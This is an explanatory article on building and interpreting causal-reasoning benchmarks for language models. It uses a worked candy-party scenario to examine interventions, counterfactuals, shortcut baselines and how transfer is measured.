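# Causal reasoning benchmarks for language models built from small hand-written scenarios: their design and what they show about generalisation

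## What a causal puzzle is and the ideas it rests on

A causal puzzle for language models is a short invented story whose rules fix how each event depends on the others. The model reads the story and answers questions about what happens, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if one thing had been different. Because the rules are complete, a few lines of code can compute every right answer. Researchers use these puzzles to test whether a model reasons about causes or repeats patterns from its training text, and whether practice on one causal relation helps it with another.

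*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal puzzle small enough to solve by hand. A host hands out candies to four guests at a party. Anna is happy if she gets at least four candies, and Bill if he gets at least six. Cory is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy or if he gets at least eight candies himself. Dave's rule is the same as Cory's, except that his threshold is ten. The story ends with the number of candies each guest gets and a question about whether one of them, such as Dave, is happy.

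Suppose Anna gets 5 candies, Bill 7, Cory 3 and Dave 2. A factual question is whether Dave is happy. He is, because Anna and Bill have both reached their thresholds, even though his own two candies are far short of ten. A second question is whether Dave would be happy at the same party if Anna were not happy, "regardless of the candy distribution". He would not, because his first condition requires both Anna and Bill to be happy, and two candies do not meet his second. If Dave had received 11 candies, the answer to both questions would be yes, because his own share would have been enough.

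### Graph, equations and context

Each guest's happiness is a variable with two values, and the rules determine which variables depend on which. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the candy party, Anna and Bill each have an arrow to Cory and an arrow to Dave. An arrow also runs to each guest from that guest's own candy count. No arrow joins Anna to Bill, or Cory to Dave.

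The graph leaves out how causes combine. It would look the same if Dave needed only one of Anna and Bill to be happy. Structural equations, the formulas that compute each variable from its direct causes and outside inputs, supply the missing part. With A for "Anna is happy", N_A for the number of candies she gets, and so on for the others, they are:

```
A = (N_A ≥ 4)
B = (N_B ≥ 6)
C = (A and B) or (N_C ≥ 8)
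D = (A and B) or (N_D ≥ 10)
```

The equals sign in these equations works in one direction only. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, compare it to an assignment statement in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left. If someone cheers Dave up with a present, the equations leave the amount of candy in his hand and Anna's mood unchanged.

The candy counts are exogenous, which means they come from outside the system and no equation computes them. The equations compute the four happiness variables, which are called endogenous. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables, so the party above has the context (5, 7, 3, 2). In a model without loops, a context determines the value of every variable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). This makes the puzzle easy to mark, because the correct answer can be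 found by choosing four counts and working through the equations in order. Hüyük and colleagues draw each count at random from 1 to 12.

An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. Making Anna unhappy by intervention is written do(A = 0). To compute its effect, one replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and leaves the other three equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrow from Anna's candies to Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who pours kerosene into a gas grill and lights it with a match. This sets the flame regardless of the gas knob and the igniter, but the flame still determines how the meat cooks, as it did before.

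In the candy party, the phrase about the candy distribution serves this purpose in plain English. Anna still has her 5 candies, and the supposition breaks only the link between her candies and her mood. Without the phrase, a reader might reason backwards from Anna's unhappiness that she must have received fewer than four candies, so perhaps the others received more and Dave got his ten after all. That inference would be sensible at a real party, but it is a mistake in this puzzle.

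A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in the same case had one variable been different. "Dave would not have been happy had Anna not been" is a true counterfactual about this party, with these candies. The story states the context, so checking the claim takes only an intervention. When a story hides some inputs, the reader must first infer them from the observed facts, a step called abduction. Suppose a version reports that Anna, Bill and Dave are all happy but gives no counts. Dave's happiness is no evidence about his candies, because Anna and Bill would have made him happy anyway. Every count from 1 to 12 remains equally likely for him, and three of the twelve reach his threshold, so the chance that he would still have been happy had Anna not been is one quarter.

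### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels. As Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets them out, they are:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is Y = y, given that one sees X = x?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is Y = y if one makes X equal x?
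- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): how likely is it that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′?

Cory and Dave show how observing a variable differs from intervening on it. Under the equations, Dave is happy at about 58% of all parties with counts drawn from 1 to 12. Among the parties where Cory is happy, Dave is happy about 74% of the time, because Anna and Bill are often both happy when Cory is. But making Cory happy, do(C = 1), leaves Dave's rate at 58%, because Cory's happiness has no effect on Dave's.

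Pearl claims that information from a lower level of the hierarchy cannot answer a question on a higher one. Records of who was happy at a thousand parties would show how Cory's happiness is correlated with Dave's, but not whether cheering up Cory would make Dave happier. In Pearl's example, a shop cannot predict from sales data alone what will happen if it doubles its price, because customers may react differently than they did to past price rises. Experiments are also limited, because a trial can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but cannot show how the treated patients would have fared without it.

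A puzzle avoids all this by stating the whole causal model. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, test language models on random graphs of ten variables and state every mechanism in the prompt. They point out that the three levels then require the same knowledge and differ only in the kind of reasoning. Association questions usually become harder than intervention questions, because an observation has to be traced back to its possible causes, while the effects of an intervention can be worked out by following the mechanisms forwards. In the Cory and Dave example, finding the 74% requires calculating a conditional probability, while the 58% under intervention is just Dave's ordinary rate. A language model that does well on the counterfactual questions of a fully stated puzzle has therefore carried out a procedure correctly. The puzzle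 does not test how a machine might acquire a causal model from data, which was Pearl's concern.

### Why researchers invent the story

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) notes that data from real interventions are limited and costly, and that an individual's counterfactual outcome can never be observed. Answers to counterfactual questions about real cases therefore can't be checked directly. *CauSim* instead writes causal models as programs, so that running a program gives the answer to any causal question about it. The candy party can be written as a four-line program of this kind.

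The other difficulty is that a model may answer from memory. A model's answer that smoking causes lung cancer may come straight from its training text, which contains the claim many times. That text is much less likely to describe what happens to Dave when Anna is unhappy. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024), which has an earlier candy party with three people and twenty candies, relies on counterfactual prompts because the imagined situations are unlikely to be in the training set. Newer work takes more precautions. Astorga and colleagues build test models from variables with meaningless names, such as four-letter nonsense strings, to keep prior knowledge of a subject from helping. *CausalDS* (Leban and Saarinen, 2026) generates both the causal models and the accompanying stories synthetically to reduce the risk of memorisation.

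A single hand-written puzzle gives weaker protection than either. Once it is public, its text, including its thresholds, can enter the training data of later models. Changing the candy counts does not fix this, because the equations stay the same.

Inventing a scenario also limits what the test can measure. If the story states its rules, the test can't measure whether a model could have discovered them. Astorga and colleagues treat understanding how a system behaves and reasoning causally about it as distinct capabilities. For example, knowing the laws of physics is not enough to work out where a ball would have landed after a different push. Causal puzzles supply the rules and test whether a model can reason causally with them.

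### Training on puzzles, and the trouble with held-out tests

A program can generate any number of solved puzzles, so they also serve as training material, and three training methods recur in this literature. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers, making it more likely to produce them. For the candy party, Hüyük and colleagues compute whether the right answer is yes or no and have a second language model write it out as a sentence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. It needs no separate model to score the answers, and for a puzzle the pair can be a right and a wrong answer that the model itself produced. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards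 (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them and rewards the correct ones. Lu and colleagues, for example, give four fifths of the reward for a probability within about 0.01 of the computed one, and the rest for correct formatting.

Researchers usually check such training with a held-out test, training the model on some examples and measuring its performance on the rest. For the candy party, this would mean training on how Anna's happiness affects Dave's under some candy counts and testing the same relation under others. Hüyük and colleagues argue that such a test cannot distinguish a model that has learned to reason from one that is still recalling its training examples.

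If the question supposes that Anna is not happy, Dave's equation reduces to D = (N_D ≥ 10). If it supposes that she is happy, the equation becomes D = B or (N_D ≥ 10), where B is N_B ≥ 6. A model could therefore learn two rules. When the question says Anna is not happy, the answer is yes if the last number is at least 10. When it says she is happy, the answer is yes if the last number is at least 10 or the second is at least 6. These rules give the right answer in every context, including those absent from training, but a model could follow them without having learned that Dave's happiness depends on two other people. A model that worked through the story each time would give the same answers, so testing with new candy counts can't distinguish the two models.

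The recipe for Dave could give the wrong answer to a question about Cory. Suppose Cory has 9 candies and Dave has 2, and again Anna is not happy. Cory has reached his own threshold of eight, so the right answer is yes. The recipe uses the last number, Dave's 2, and gives no.

For this reason researchers measure two things separately. In-domain performance is performance on new contexts of the causal relation used in training. Transfer is performance on a causal relation, graph, question type or subject that the training did not use. Hüyük and colleagues consider handling unseen inputs useful and far from trivial, as when practice in multiplying numbers of two to four digits carries over to numbers of five to seven. But they think reasoning means breaking a problem into its basic components and combining these in new ways, and a fixed problem gives a model no chance to do this. They apply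 the same standard to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains examples solved step by step. Better answers to questions of the same form may be good imitation rather than reasoning.

By this argument, a shortcut could produce a perfect in-domain score, but whether a given model took the shortcut is an empirical question. Failure to transfer is not conclusive evidence that it did, since a model might reason soundly about one relation and fail on another for an unrelated reason. Transfer also comes in degrees. A test that moves from Anna's effect on Dave to Bill's effect on Dave repeats the factual question, whether Dave is happy, word for word from training, so only part of the test is new. Researchers also define transfer differently. Lu and colleagues use "within-level generalisation" for tests that keep the type of question fixed but use causal models that never appeared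 in training, which is already a form of transfer on the definitions above.

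## From causal graph to written scenario

It makes sense to start a causal puzzle with its graph, because the graph determines which kinds of transfer the puzzle can test. Training a model on Anna's effect on Dave and testing it on Bill's requires a graph in which Dave has at least two causes. Testing whether a model can chain one effect onto another requires a variable between the first cause and the final effect.

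Each variable then needs a rule. In Hüyük and colleagues' candy-party scenario, every guest whose happiness depends on other guests can also become happy from their own candies, so the answer can depend on the number of candies. If Dave's rule required only that Anna and Bill both be happy, making Anna unhappy would make Dave unhappy at every party, and a model could answer without reading how many candies anyone got.

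The author has to choose thresholds and input distributions together, because both affect how often each condition holds. When counts are uniformly distributed over the whole numbers from 1 to 12, a guest reaches a threshold of k with probability (13 − k)/12. Anna is therefore happy at three quarters of parties and Bill at seven twelfths, while Dave has enough candies of his own at one quarter.

The story is a template with blanks for the counts. The factual template asks whether a named guest is happy. The interventional template adds a supposition, with blanks for the guest and for "is" or "is not". For each context, a program checks whether the cause is present and fills in the opposite, so if Anna is happy at the party, the supposition is that she is not, and vice versa. Hüyük and colleagues sample 100 contexts for each causal relation and collect ten answers to each question.

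The right answers come from running the equations twice. For Anna's effect on Dave this takes a few lines of Python:

```
def dave_happy(n_a, n_b, n_d, anna=None):
    A = (n_a >= 4) if anna is None else anna
    B = (n_b >= 6)
    return (A and B) or (n_d >= 10)

dave_happy(5, 7, 2)               # factual: True
dave_happy(5, 7, 2, anna=False)   # counterfactual: False
```

The optional argument `anna` is the intervention.

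### Eight cases among 20,736 parties

Four guests with twelve possible candy counts each give 12⁴ = 20,736 contexts. But only three facts about a party matter for questions about Anna's effect on Dave: whether Anna has at least 4 candies, whether Bill has at least 6, and whether Dave has at least 10. These three yes/no facts give eight logically distinct cases.

| Anna ≥ 4 | Bill ≥ 6 | Dave ≥ 10 | Contexts | Is Dave happy? | With Anna's mood reversed? |
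|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,268 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 6,804 | yes | **no** |
| yes | no | yes | 1,620 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | 4,860 | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | 756 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | 2,268 | no | **yes** |
| no | no | yes | 540 | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | 1,620 | no | no |

A random sample of 100 parties usually contains all eight logical situations the relation can produce. Even the rarest, which occurs in 2.6% of contexts, is missing from only about 7% of such samples. A model trained on 100 parties has therefore probably had examples of all eight, and a held-out party requires it to compare new numbers with the same thresholds.

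The table also gives the scores that a model could reach without reasoning. Reversing Anna's mood changes Dave's only when Bill is happy and Dave is short of ten candies, which has probability 7/12 × 3/4 = 7/16. In the other 9/16 of contexts, the factual and counterfactual answers are the same. A model that answers the factual question perfectly and ignores the supposition therefore scores 56% on the counterfactual questions. Always answering "no" scores higher, at 41/64, or 64%.

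Other shortcuts score higher. A model could repeat the supposition, answering "yes" if the question supposes that Anna is happy and "no" if it supposes that she is not. That scores 47/64, or 73%, again without using the candy counts. A model that ignores Anna and Bill and answers "yes" whenever Dave has at least ten candies scores 57/64, or 89%. It fails only where Anna starts out unhappy, Bill is happy and Dave has fewer than ten candies, which is 11% of parties. Against a 50% chance baseline, any of these scores would look like some grasp of counterfactuals.

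Changing the thresholds can weaken some shortcuts but strengthen another. If Anna's threshold becomes 7 and Bill's 4, while Dave's stays at 10, the intervention changes the answer in 9/16 of contexts, so ignoring it scores only 44%. The best constant answer scores 53%, and looking only at Dave's candies falls to 72%. But repeating the supposition rises to 78%, because one guest's happiness never makes another guest unhappy. Whenever the supposition about Anna changes Dave's mood, it changes it to match hers, so repeating the supposition is right in every context that the intervention affects.

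Changing the thresholds thus weakens some shortcuts and strengthens another. Reporting accuracy separately for contexts where the intervention changes the answer and contexts where it does not is more reliable. With the original thresholds, a model that ignores the supposition scores 0% on the 9,072 contexts where the answer changes and 100% on the rest. A model that repeats the supposition scores 100% on the first group and 53% on the second. An author could also add a guest who is happy only when Anna is not, which would break the link between the supposition and the answer. The shortcut based on Dave's candies is harder to detect because it gives the right answer in three quarters of the first group and all of the second. Detecting it requires enough parties at which Anna starts out unhappy.

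### Three graphs for one party

Hüyük and colleagues wrote three versions of the candy party because the four-guest version cannot cover everything they wanted to test. Its graph has two causes, Anna and Bill, and two effects, Cory and Dave. It can test whether a model trained on Anna's effect on Dave generalises to her effect on Cory, where the cause is the same but the effect is new. It can also test generalisation to a new cause with a familiar effect. But no guest is affected by one guest and in turn affects another, so it cannot test whether a model combines one guest's effect on a second with the second's effect on a third.

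The other two versions drop Dave and arrange the remaining guests in a chain. In the plain chain, Anna affects Bill and Bill affects Cory:

```
A = (N_A ≥ 5)
B = A or (N_B ≥ 7)
C = B or (N_C ≥ 9)
```

The third version keeps the first two equations and changes Cory's to C = (A and B) or (N_C ≥ 9). Anna now affects Cory directly as well as through Bill. Both chains allow two more kinds of test. Inductive transfer means training on Anna's effect on Bill and Bill's effect on Cory, then testing on Anna's effect on Cory. Deductive transfer means training on Anna's effect on Cory and one of the other two effects, then testing on the remaining one. The direct arrow should make deduction harder, because one can no longer tell from Anna's total effect on Cory how much of it passes through Bill.

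In the third version, Bill is happy whenever Anna is, so both are happy exactly when Anna is, and Bill makes no difference to any factual question about Cory. Only an intervention on Bill can make him unhappy while Anna is happy. If Bill is happy and the intervention makes him unhappy, Cory's happiness depends only on his own candies. The same is true if Bill is unhappy and the intervention makes him happy, because Anna is still unhappy. The right answer to every counterfactual question about Bill's effect on Cory is therefore "yes" if Cory has at least nine candies and "no" otherwise, so a model could score 100% on these questions by checking only how many candies Cory has. If Cory had needed only one of his two friends to be happy, the answer would also have depended on Anna.

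Working through the equations for all the relations shows how much the trivial baselines differ, even within one party:

| Graph | Relation | Contexts where reversing the cause changes the effect | Best constant answer to the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes, two effects | Anna → Dave | 44% | "no", 64% |
| | Bill → Dave | 56% | "no", 52% |
| | Anna → Cory | 34% | "yes", 50% |
| | Bill → Cory | 44% | "yes", 60% |
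| Plain chain | Anna → Bill | 50% | "yes", 67% |
| | Bill → Cory | 67% | "no", 56% |
| | Anna → Cory | 33% | "yes", 78% |
| Chain with direct effect | Anna → Bill | 50% | "yes", 67% |
| | Bill → Cory | 44% | "no", 67% |
| | Anna → Cory | 67% | "yes", 56% |

These differences can be mistaken for transfer. In the plain chain, a model that learned from Anna's effect on Bill only that "yes" is usually right would score 67% on that relation and 78% on Anna's effect on Cory, so it would appear to have transferred its skill and even improved. The same model would score 44% on Bill's effect on Cory, which would look like a failure to transfer. A transfer score is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline for the relation being tested.

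### A patient, a power line and a download

Hüyük and colleagues also built three applied scenarios, which they call real-world problems. The subjects are real, but the prompt again gives a short, complete set of rules.

The breast cancer scenario describes a patient called Jane. Two markers, ERPR and HER2, sort patients into four types. Jane's type, the size of her tumour and any spread to the lymph nodes determine whether she has surgery or therapy (radiotherapy or chemotherapy). The rules simplify a guideline from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, and the distributions of types and tumour sizes come from published statistics. Because several causes lead to two treatments, the graph can test a new effect of a familiar cause and a new cause of a familiar effect. It also supports one form of deduction.

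Making the scenario more realistic introduces errors that the candy party scenario avoids. Half of the simulated patients have the type Luminal A. In the story they all have surgery and therapy isn't mentioned, while under the equations they get no therapy, so a model has to assume that no mention means no therapy. Patients of two other types with a small tumour and affected lymph nodes, about one simulated patient in forty, get neither surgery nor therapy. Tumour sizes come from normal distributions with no lower limit. For one type the mean is 3.32 cm and the standard deviation 3.64 cm, which yields a negative size about 18% of the time. The equations also make tumour size depend on cancer type, so a patient with a different marker might have had a tumour of a different size. But the story gives the size as a fact, and a reader would naturally keep it fixed.

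In the transmission line scenario, three measured factors count as "close to zero" when they are below 0.1. One such factor means a line-to-line fault and exactly two mean a line-to-ground fault; which factors they are determines the specific fault. Because the graph runs from factors to general fault to specific fault, the scenario can test induction as well as new causes and new effects. However, the equation for a line-to-ground fault contradicts the text by also including the case in which all three factors are close to zero. Such cases might be rare among the sampled measurements, but an intervention can create them directly. If two factors are already close to zero and the intervention sets the third close to zero too, a model that follows the text will answer "no" and the program will mark it wrong.

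The download scenario adapts a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Carla downloads a file of 50 to 300 GB at 2 GB a minute, and after 100 minutes Windows forces a restart that takes 10 to 30 minutes. The variables are whether the file is twice the size, whether the restart comes before the download finishes, and whether the download takes more than 120 minutes. File size affects the total time both directly and through the restart, just as Anna affects Cory in the third candy party. The scenario can test induction and both forms of deduction, but it has too few variables for the tests that swap one cause or effect for another.

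The scenario also has two weaknesses as a test of counterfactuals. No file starts out doubled, so questions can be about what doubling would do but not about what would have happened without it. Also, adding or removing the restart seldom changes whether the download exceeds 120 minutes. It does so only when the download time alone falls short of 120 minutes by less than the length of the restart. With the stated ranges, that happens in about 16% of contexts, so a model that ignores the intervention would score about 84%.

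The wording is also looser than in the candy party scenario. The questions have the form "if Windows had not forced a restart before the download was complete", with no equivalent of "regardless of the candy distribution". A reader could reasonably suppose that there was no restart because the file was smaller, and then work out a shorter download, but the equations keep the file size unchanged.

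### Drawing the graph at random

A program can choose the graph as well as the numbers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have the Generalization Ability in Conducting Causal Inference?*, place events in five or six tiers, with one to three events per tier, and allow arrows only from higher tiers to lower ones, which rules out loops. The program adds arrows at random, gives each event a rule built from "and", "or" and "not", and turns the rules into Python to compute the answers. Each event gets a random string for a name, such as "thepxexqaac", sometimes combined with a term from biology, chemistry, economics or physics, as in "decrease of ybihxaac virus". Some of the 4,188 resulting questions are about what happens or would have happened. Others require finding all the causal paths between two events, or the events one would have to hold fixed to separate a causal effect from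 correlation.

Generating graphs at random makes it easy to vary their size, which isn't possible with a single puzzle. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o found the causal paths correctly for 92.5% of questions on graphs with one event in each of five tiers, but for 23.6% on graphs with two events in each of six tiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing only on small graphs may overstate a model's ability. They tested models from 2024, which newer ones have overtaken, but the effect of size is still a reason for caution about any single small graph, including the party of four.

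Names also affected accuracy. Adding subject terms to the random strings lowered the accuracy of almost all of the five models on three of the four kinds of question, even though "ybihxaac virus" means no more than "ybihxaac". The exception was the question about which events to hold fixed, where every model averaged between 20% and 30% anyway. Wang and colleagues think the familiar words prompted the models to draw on common knowledge.

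Generated text can be ambiguous because its rules take the form "this event happens if that event happens", while the program treats "if" as "if and only if". The candy party scenario also treats "if" this way, but there people readily take "Dave will be happy if" as the whole rule about Dave. With invented events, a careful reader might answer that the rules do not settle what happens when the condition fails. This may be one reason why GPT-4o, without examples in the prompt, scored only 33% on counterfactual questions about the smallest graphs, where each question concerned a single event.

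The format of a question can also affect scores. *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses random graphs of four to nine nodes, labelled with letters in shuffled order, and tests the same concepts in six formats, including yes/no, multiple choice and "find all". The six models tested did best when asked whether something was true or existed, and worse when they had to list or count. For three models, the gap between formats exceeded 35 percentage points. Chen and colleagues warn that relying on the easier formats can overstate a model's understanding, which is a concern for the candy party questions because they are all yes/no. They also compare each score with random guessing, and treat beating it as the first of four signs that a model understands a graph.

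Lu and colleagues avoid the problems of wording by leaving out the story. Their program begins with a random number of unconnected variables, adds others with one or two parents each until there are ten, and shuffles the labels. It then draws a probability table for every variable and prints the whole specification in the prompt. Training uses 80 such causal models and testing uses 200 others. A bare specification leaves little room for misreading, and an exact algorithm computes the answers. But the test no longer measures whether a language model can find the causal structure in ordinary prose, which is much of what the candy party scenario requires.

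### Questions the intervention does not affect

A program that picks graphs and interventions at random will often pick an intervention that changes nothing. One of the sample questions of Wang and colleagues is an example. With letters in place of the invented names, the rules are:

- G happens if N happens.
- T happens if G happens.
- V happens if T happens and G does not.
- B happens if G does not happen, or if T and V both happen.

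N has happened, which causes G, and the question is whether B would happen if T had not happened. G rules out V and the first route to B. The second route requires V, so it fails too. B does not happen with or without T, so a model that ignored the supposition about T would still answer correctly.

With one worked example, GPT-4o answered 43% of counterfactual questions correctly on the smallest graphs and 63% on the largest, a difference that Wang and colleagues do not explain. It may arise from questions where the counterfactual answer is the same as the factual one. In a graph of fifteen events, changing an event picked at random may well have no effect on the event in question, so a model could be right more often by giving the factual answer. Nobody has tested this explanation.

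Lu and colleagues use questions whose answers are probabilities rounded to two decimal places. They found that in many of them, the intervention or observation did not measurably change the probability of the target. Their main analysis drops these questions, and an appendix gives the results with them included.

The same filter would work badly on the candy party. It would keep the 9,072 contexts in which Anna's mood changes Dave's and remove the other 11,664. A model that ignored the supposition would then score 0%, as intended, but one that repeated it would score 100%. In a yes/no puzzle, knowing that the answer changes is enough to know the new answer. A probability could change to many different values, so the filter reveals much less. For the candy party, it is better to keep both kinds of context and report them separately.

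### Who checks the scenario?

Language models can now write the scenarios themselves. Astorga and colleagues have a model build each causal model as a Python program, adding one variable at a time and checking the program each time. Earlier work generated code from templates, which reduces errors but limits the graphs to a predetermined set. Building the program step by step produced valid programs more reliably than generating it all at once, and the advantage grew with the number of variables.

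The harder step is moving between code and prose. Astorga and colleagues asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to turn a clinical scale for stroke severity into a program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, compared with 20 when it wrote the program in one go. To check stories written from programs, they have a model translate each story back into code and confirm that the new program behaves like the original. This catches many errors, but it can miss an ambiguous sentence if the model guesses the intended meaning.

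They guard against lucky guesses by requiring the value of every variable the equations compute, not only the one in question. At the candy party, this would mean predicting the mood of all four guests after the intervention. The best guess that ignores the candy counts would then be right at 34% of parties, compared with 73% when predicting only Dave's mood.

Hand-written scenarios are easier to check mainly because a person can read each one from start to finish. The mismatch in the transmission line scenario shows that reading is not always enough. Each of the three factors is either "close to zero" or "not close to zero", which gives only eight combinations, and comparing the text with the equations for each combination would have exposed the error.

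## What the questions ask: facts, interventions and counterfactuals

Ravi orders six catering trays for an office lunch. Each tray costs $68, the caterer takes 14% off the price of the trays, and a service fee of unknown size applies to each one. The total is $353.88. What would eleven trays have cost? Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use problems like this because they require all three steps of a full counterfactual:

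1. Abduction: infer the hidden input from what happened. Six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3.00 must be the fee, so it is 50 cents a tray.
2. Intervention: replace six trays with eleven, and keep the price, the discount and the inferred fee.
3. Prediction: work out the result. Eleven trays cost $643.28 after the discount, and the fees add $5.50, which makes $648.78.

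If the story gives the fee as 50 cents, the first step is unnecessary and the bill for six trays no longer matters. The question then has the same answer as "What do eleven trays cost?" The original question is still worded as a counterfactual, but answering it takes only an intervention and a prediction.

### A counterfactual with nothing to infer

Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many tests of counterfactual reasoning have this form. One of their examples is a test by Wu, Qiu and colleagues in which GPT-4 has to add numbers in base 9. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The change of base is unusual, but the model does not have to infer any hidden fact about the original sum. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that many studies of this kind are about robustness or bias and were not meant to test counterfactuals in the causal sense.

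The same criticism applies to the candy party. The story gives all four candy counts, so a model can answer by setting Anna's mood and working through Dave's equation, without considering whether Dave was actually happy. Hüyük and colleagues themselves use the term "interventional question templates" in their formal description. The question is also in the present tense, asking whether Dave is happy supposing that Anna is not.

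The answer can still reasonably be called a counterfactual, because it describes what would have happened at this particular party. But a high score is not evidence that a model can do abduction.

### Hiding Dave's candies

A small change to the story makes abduction matter. Suppose the story includes who is happy and every candy count except Dave's, along with the fact that the host chose each count at random from 1 to 12, which the original prompt leaves out. The table shows the probability that Dave would be happy if Anna's mood were reversed, first for a reader who ignores his actual mood and then for one who uses it.

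| Anna happy? | Bill happy? | Dave happy? | Share of parties | Chance ignoring Dave's actual mood | Chance using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| yes | no | yes | 8% | 25% | **100%** |
| yes | no | no | 23% | 25% | **0%** |
| no | yes | yes | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| no | yes | no | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| no | no | yes | 3% | 25% | **100%** |
| no | no | no | 8% | 25% | **0%** |

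In the second row, Anna and Dave are happy but Bill is not. The other two cannot be the reason Dave is happy, so he must have at least ten candies. He would still have them if Anna were unhappy, so he would certainly stay happy. A reader who skipped abduction would treat this as a new party with an unknown number of candies and put the chance that Dave is happy at one quarter.

When all three are happy, the chance that Dave would stay happy without Anna remains one quarter, so neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. This happens at 44% of parties, so deleting Dave's count would make almost half the questions unanswerable in the original format.

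Abduction changes the answer only when Bill is unhappy, which is at 42% of parties. At those parties, Anna's mood makes no difference to Dave, so the right answer is always Dave's actual mood. A model could score 100% on the questions meant to test abduction just by copying that mood from the story. The catering problem is harder to answer without abduction, because $648.78 appears nowhere in the story and the model has to use the inferred fee in a new calculation. Hidden inputs therefore test abduction better with numerical outcomes than with yes/no ones.

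### Questions with several right answers

Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately include questions with more than one right answer. Most of their test consists of short Python programs with a hidden input. The ones for training return a remainder, so several hidden values can produce the same output. A simpler program might multiply its input x by a hidden whole number r from 1 to 6 and return the remainder after division by 6. If it returned 4 for x = 2, r could be 2 or 5. If x had been 3, the program would have returned 0 for r = 2 and 3 for r = 5, so the full answer is "0 or 3".

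The prompts ask what the output "could" have been and let the model list several values. Exact match gives credit only for the complete list with nothing added, while F1 gives partial credit, so an answer with just one of two correct values earns two thirds. On the simplest programs, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 91% on F1 but 76% on exact match, which suggests that many of its wrong answers were partly right.

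A list of possible answers leaves out how likely each one is. At a party where everyone is happy, the complete list for Dave would be "yes or no", whether his chance of staying happy was one quarter or one in a thousand. Asking for a probability, as Lu and colleagues do, keeps this information but also makes the question partly a test of arithmetic.

Benchmark designers can also select the questions more carefully. For their word problems, Vashishtha and colleagues vary the hidden value and replace any problem whose answer stays the same. In the candy party, this check would remove the parties where Anna starts out unhappy and Bill is happy, because cheering Anna up makes Dave happy however many candies he has. It would keep the parties where all three are happy, so a puzzle with yes/no answers would need a second check that the observed facts determine the answer.

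### The same problem with the hidden value revealed

To measure how much abduction adds to the difficulty, Vashishtha and colleagues give models two versions of each problem. Both have the same code or story, but only one reveals the hidden value. The programs use simple if-else rules, longer nested rules, while loops or three hidden inputs. The models include o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and the open model QwQ-32B, all from 2025. Vashishtha and colleagues report that leading models' accuracy fell by 25–40% when the value was concealed.

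Their results for word problems like Ravi's show a smaller gap for most models:

| Model | Correct, value revealed | Correct, value concealed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4% | 9.0% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40.3% | 22.0% | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.4% | 39.0% | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 88.5% | 73.1% | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 79.7% | 73.1% | 6.6 |
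| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.1% | 82.2% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 68.6% | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3% | 60.7% | 14.6 |

Every model did worse with the value concealed, but how much worse depended heavily on the task. Vashishtha and colleagues write that o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on the revealed programs and got less than half of the concealed ones right. In their detailed results, this is true only of programs with three hidden inputs, where o4-mini scored 42% on exact match. It scored 76% on simple rules, 90% on longer ones and 74% on loops.

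The gap also measures more than abduction. Revealing the value leaves only one right answer, so the model no longer has to find a complete list of answers. It also shortens the calculation, since running a loop forwards is easier than working out which input would have produced a given output. A model could identify what it has to infer and still make a mistake in the calculation.

Vashishtha and colleagues try to separate these causes by having o4-mini rate each written solution from 1 to 5 for its plan and, separately, for the accuracy of its calculations. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately but did not plan better, and the 7-billion-parameter model got higher planning ratings than the 32-billion one on three of the four kinds of program. However, the ratings favour a particular method, because o4-mini was told to give low marks for trying every possible hidden value. With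 only twelve possible candy counts, that would be a sound way to find the ones that fit. Some failures are clearer, as when a model assumed that the hidden value was 3 because the problem would otherwise be "too complex to solve".

### The case for stating every input

Fully stated puzzles test counterfactual reasoning without also testing whether a model can infer hidden facts. If a model gets the question about Dave wrong when all the counts are given, it has misread a rule, ignored the supposition or made a mistake in applying the rules. If Dave's count is hidden, it may also have failed to infer the count or misunderstood how the host chose it. Every fully stated question also has one exact answer, whatever the distribution of candies.

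Such questions can also be difficult. Hüyük and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, on their applied scenarios before training it further. In the breast cancer scenario, it got 24% of the factual questions and 29% of the questions with a supposition wrong. In the power line scenario, it got 16% and 27% wrong.

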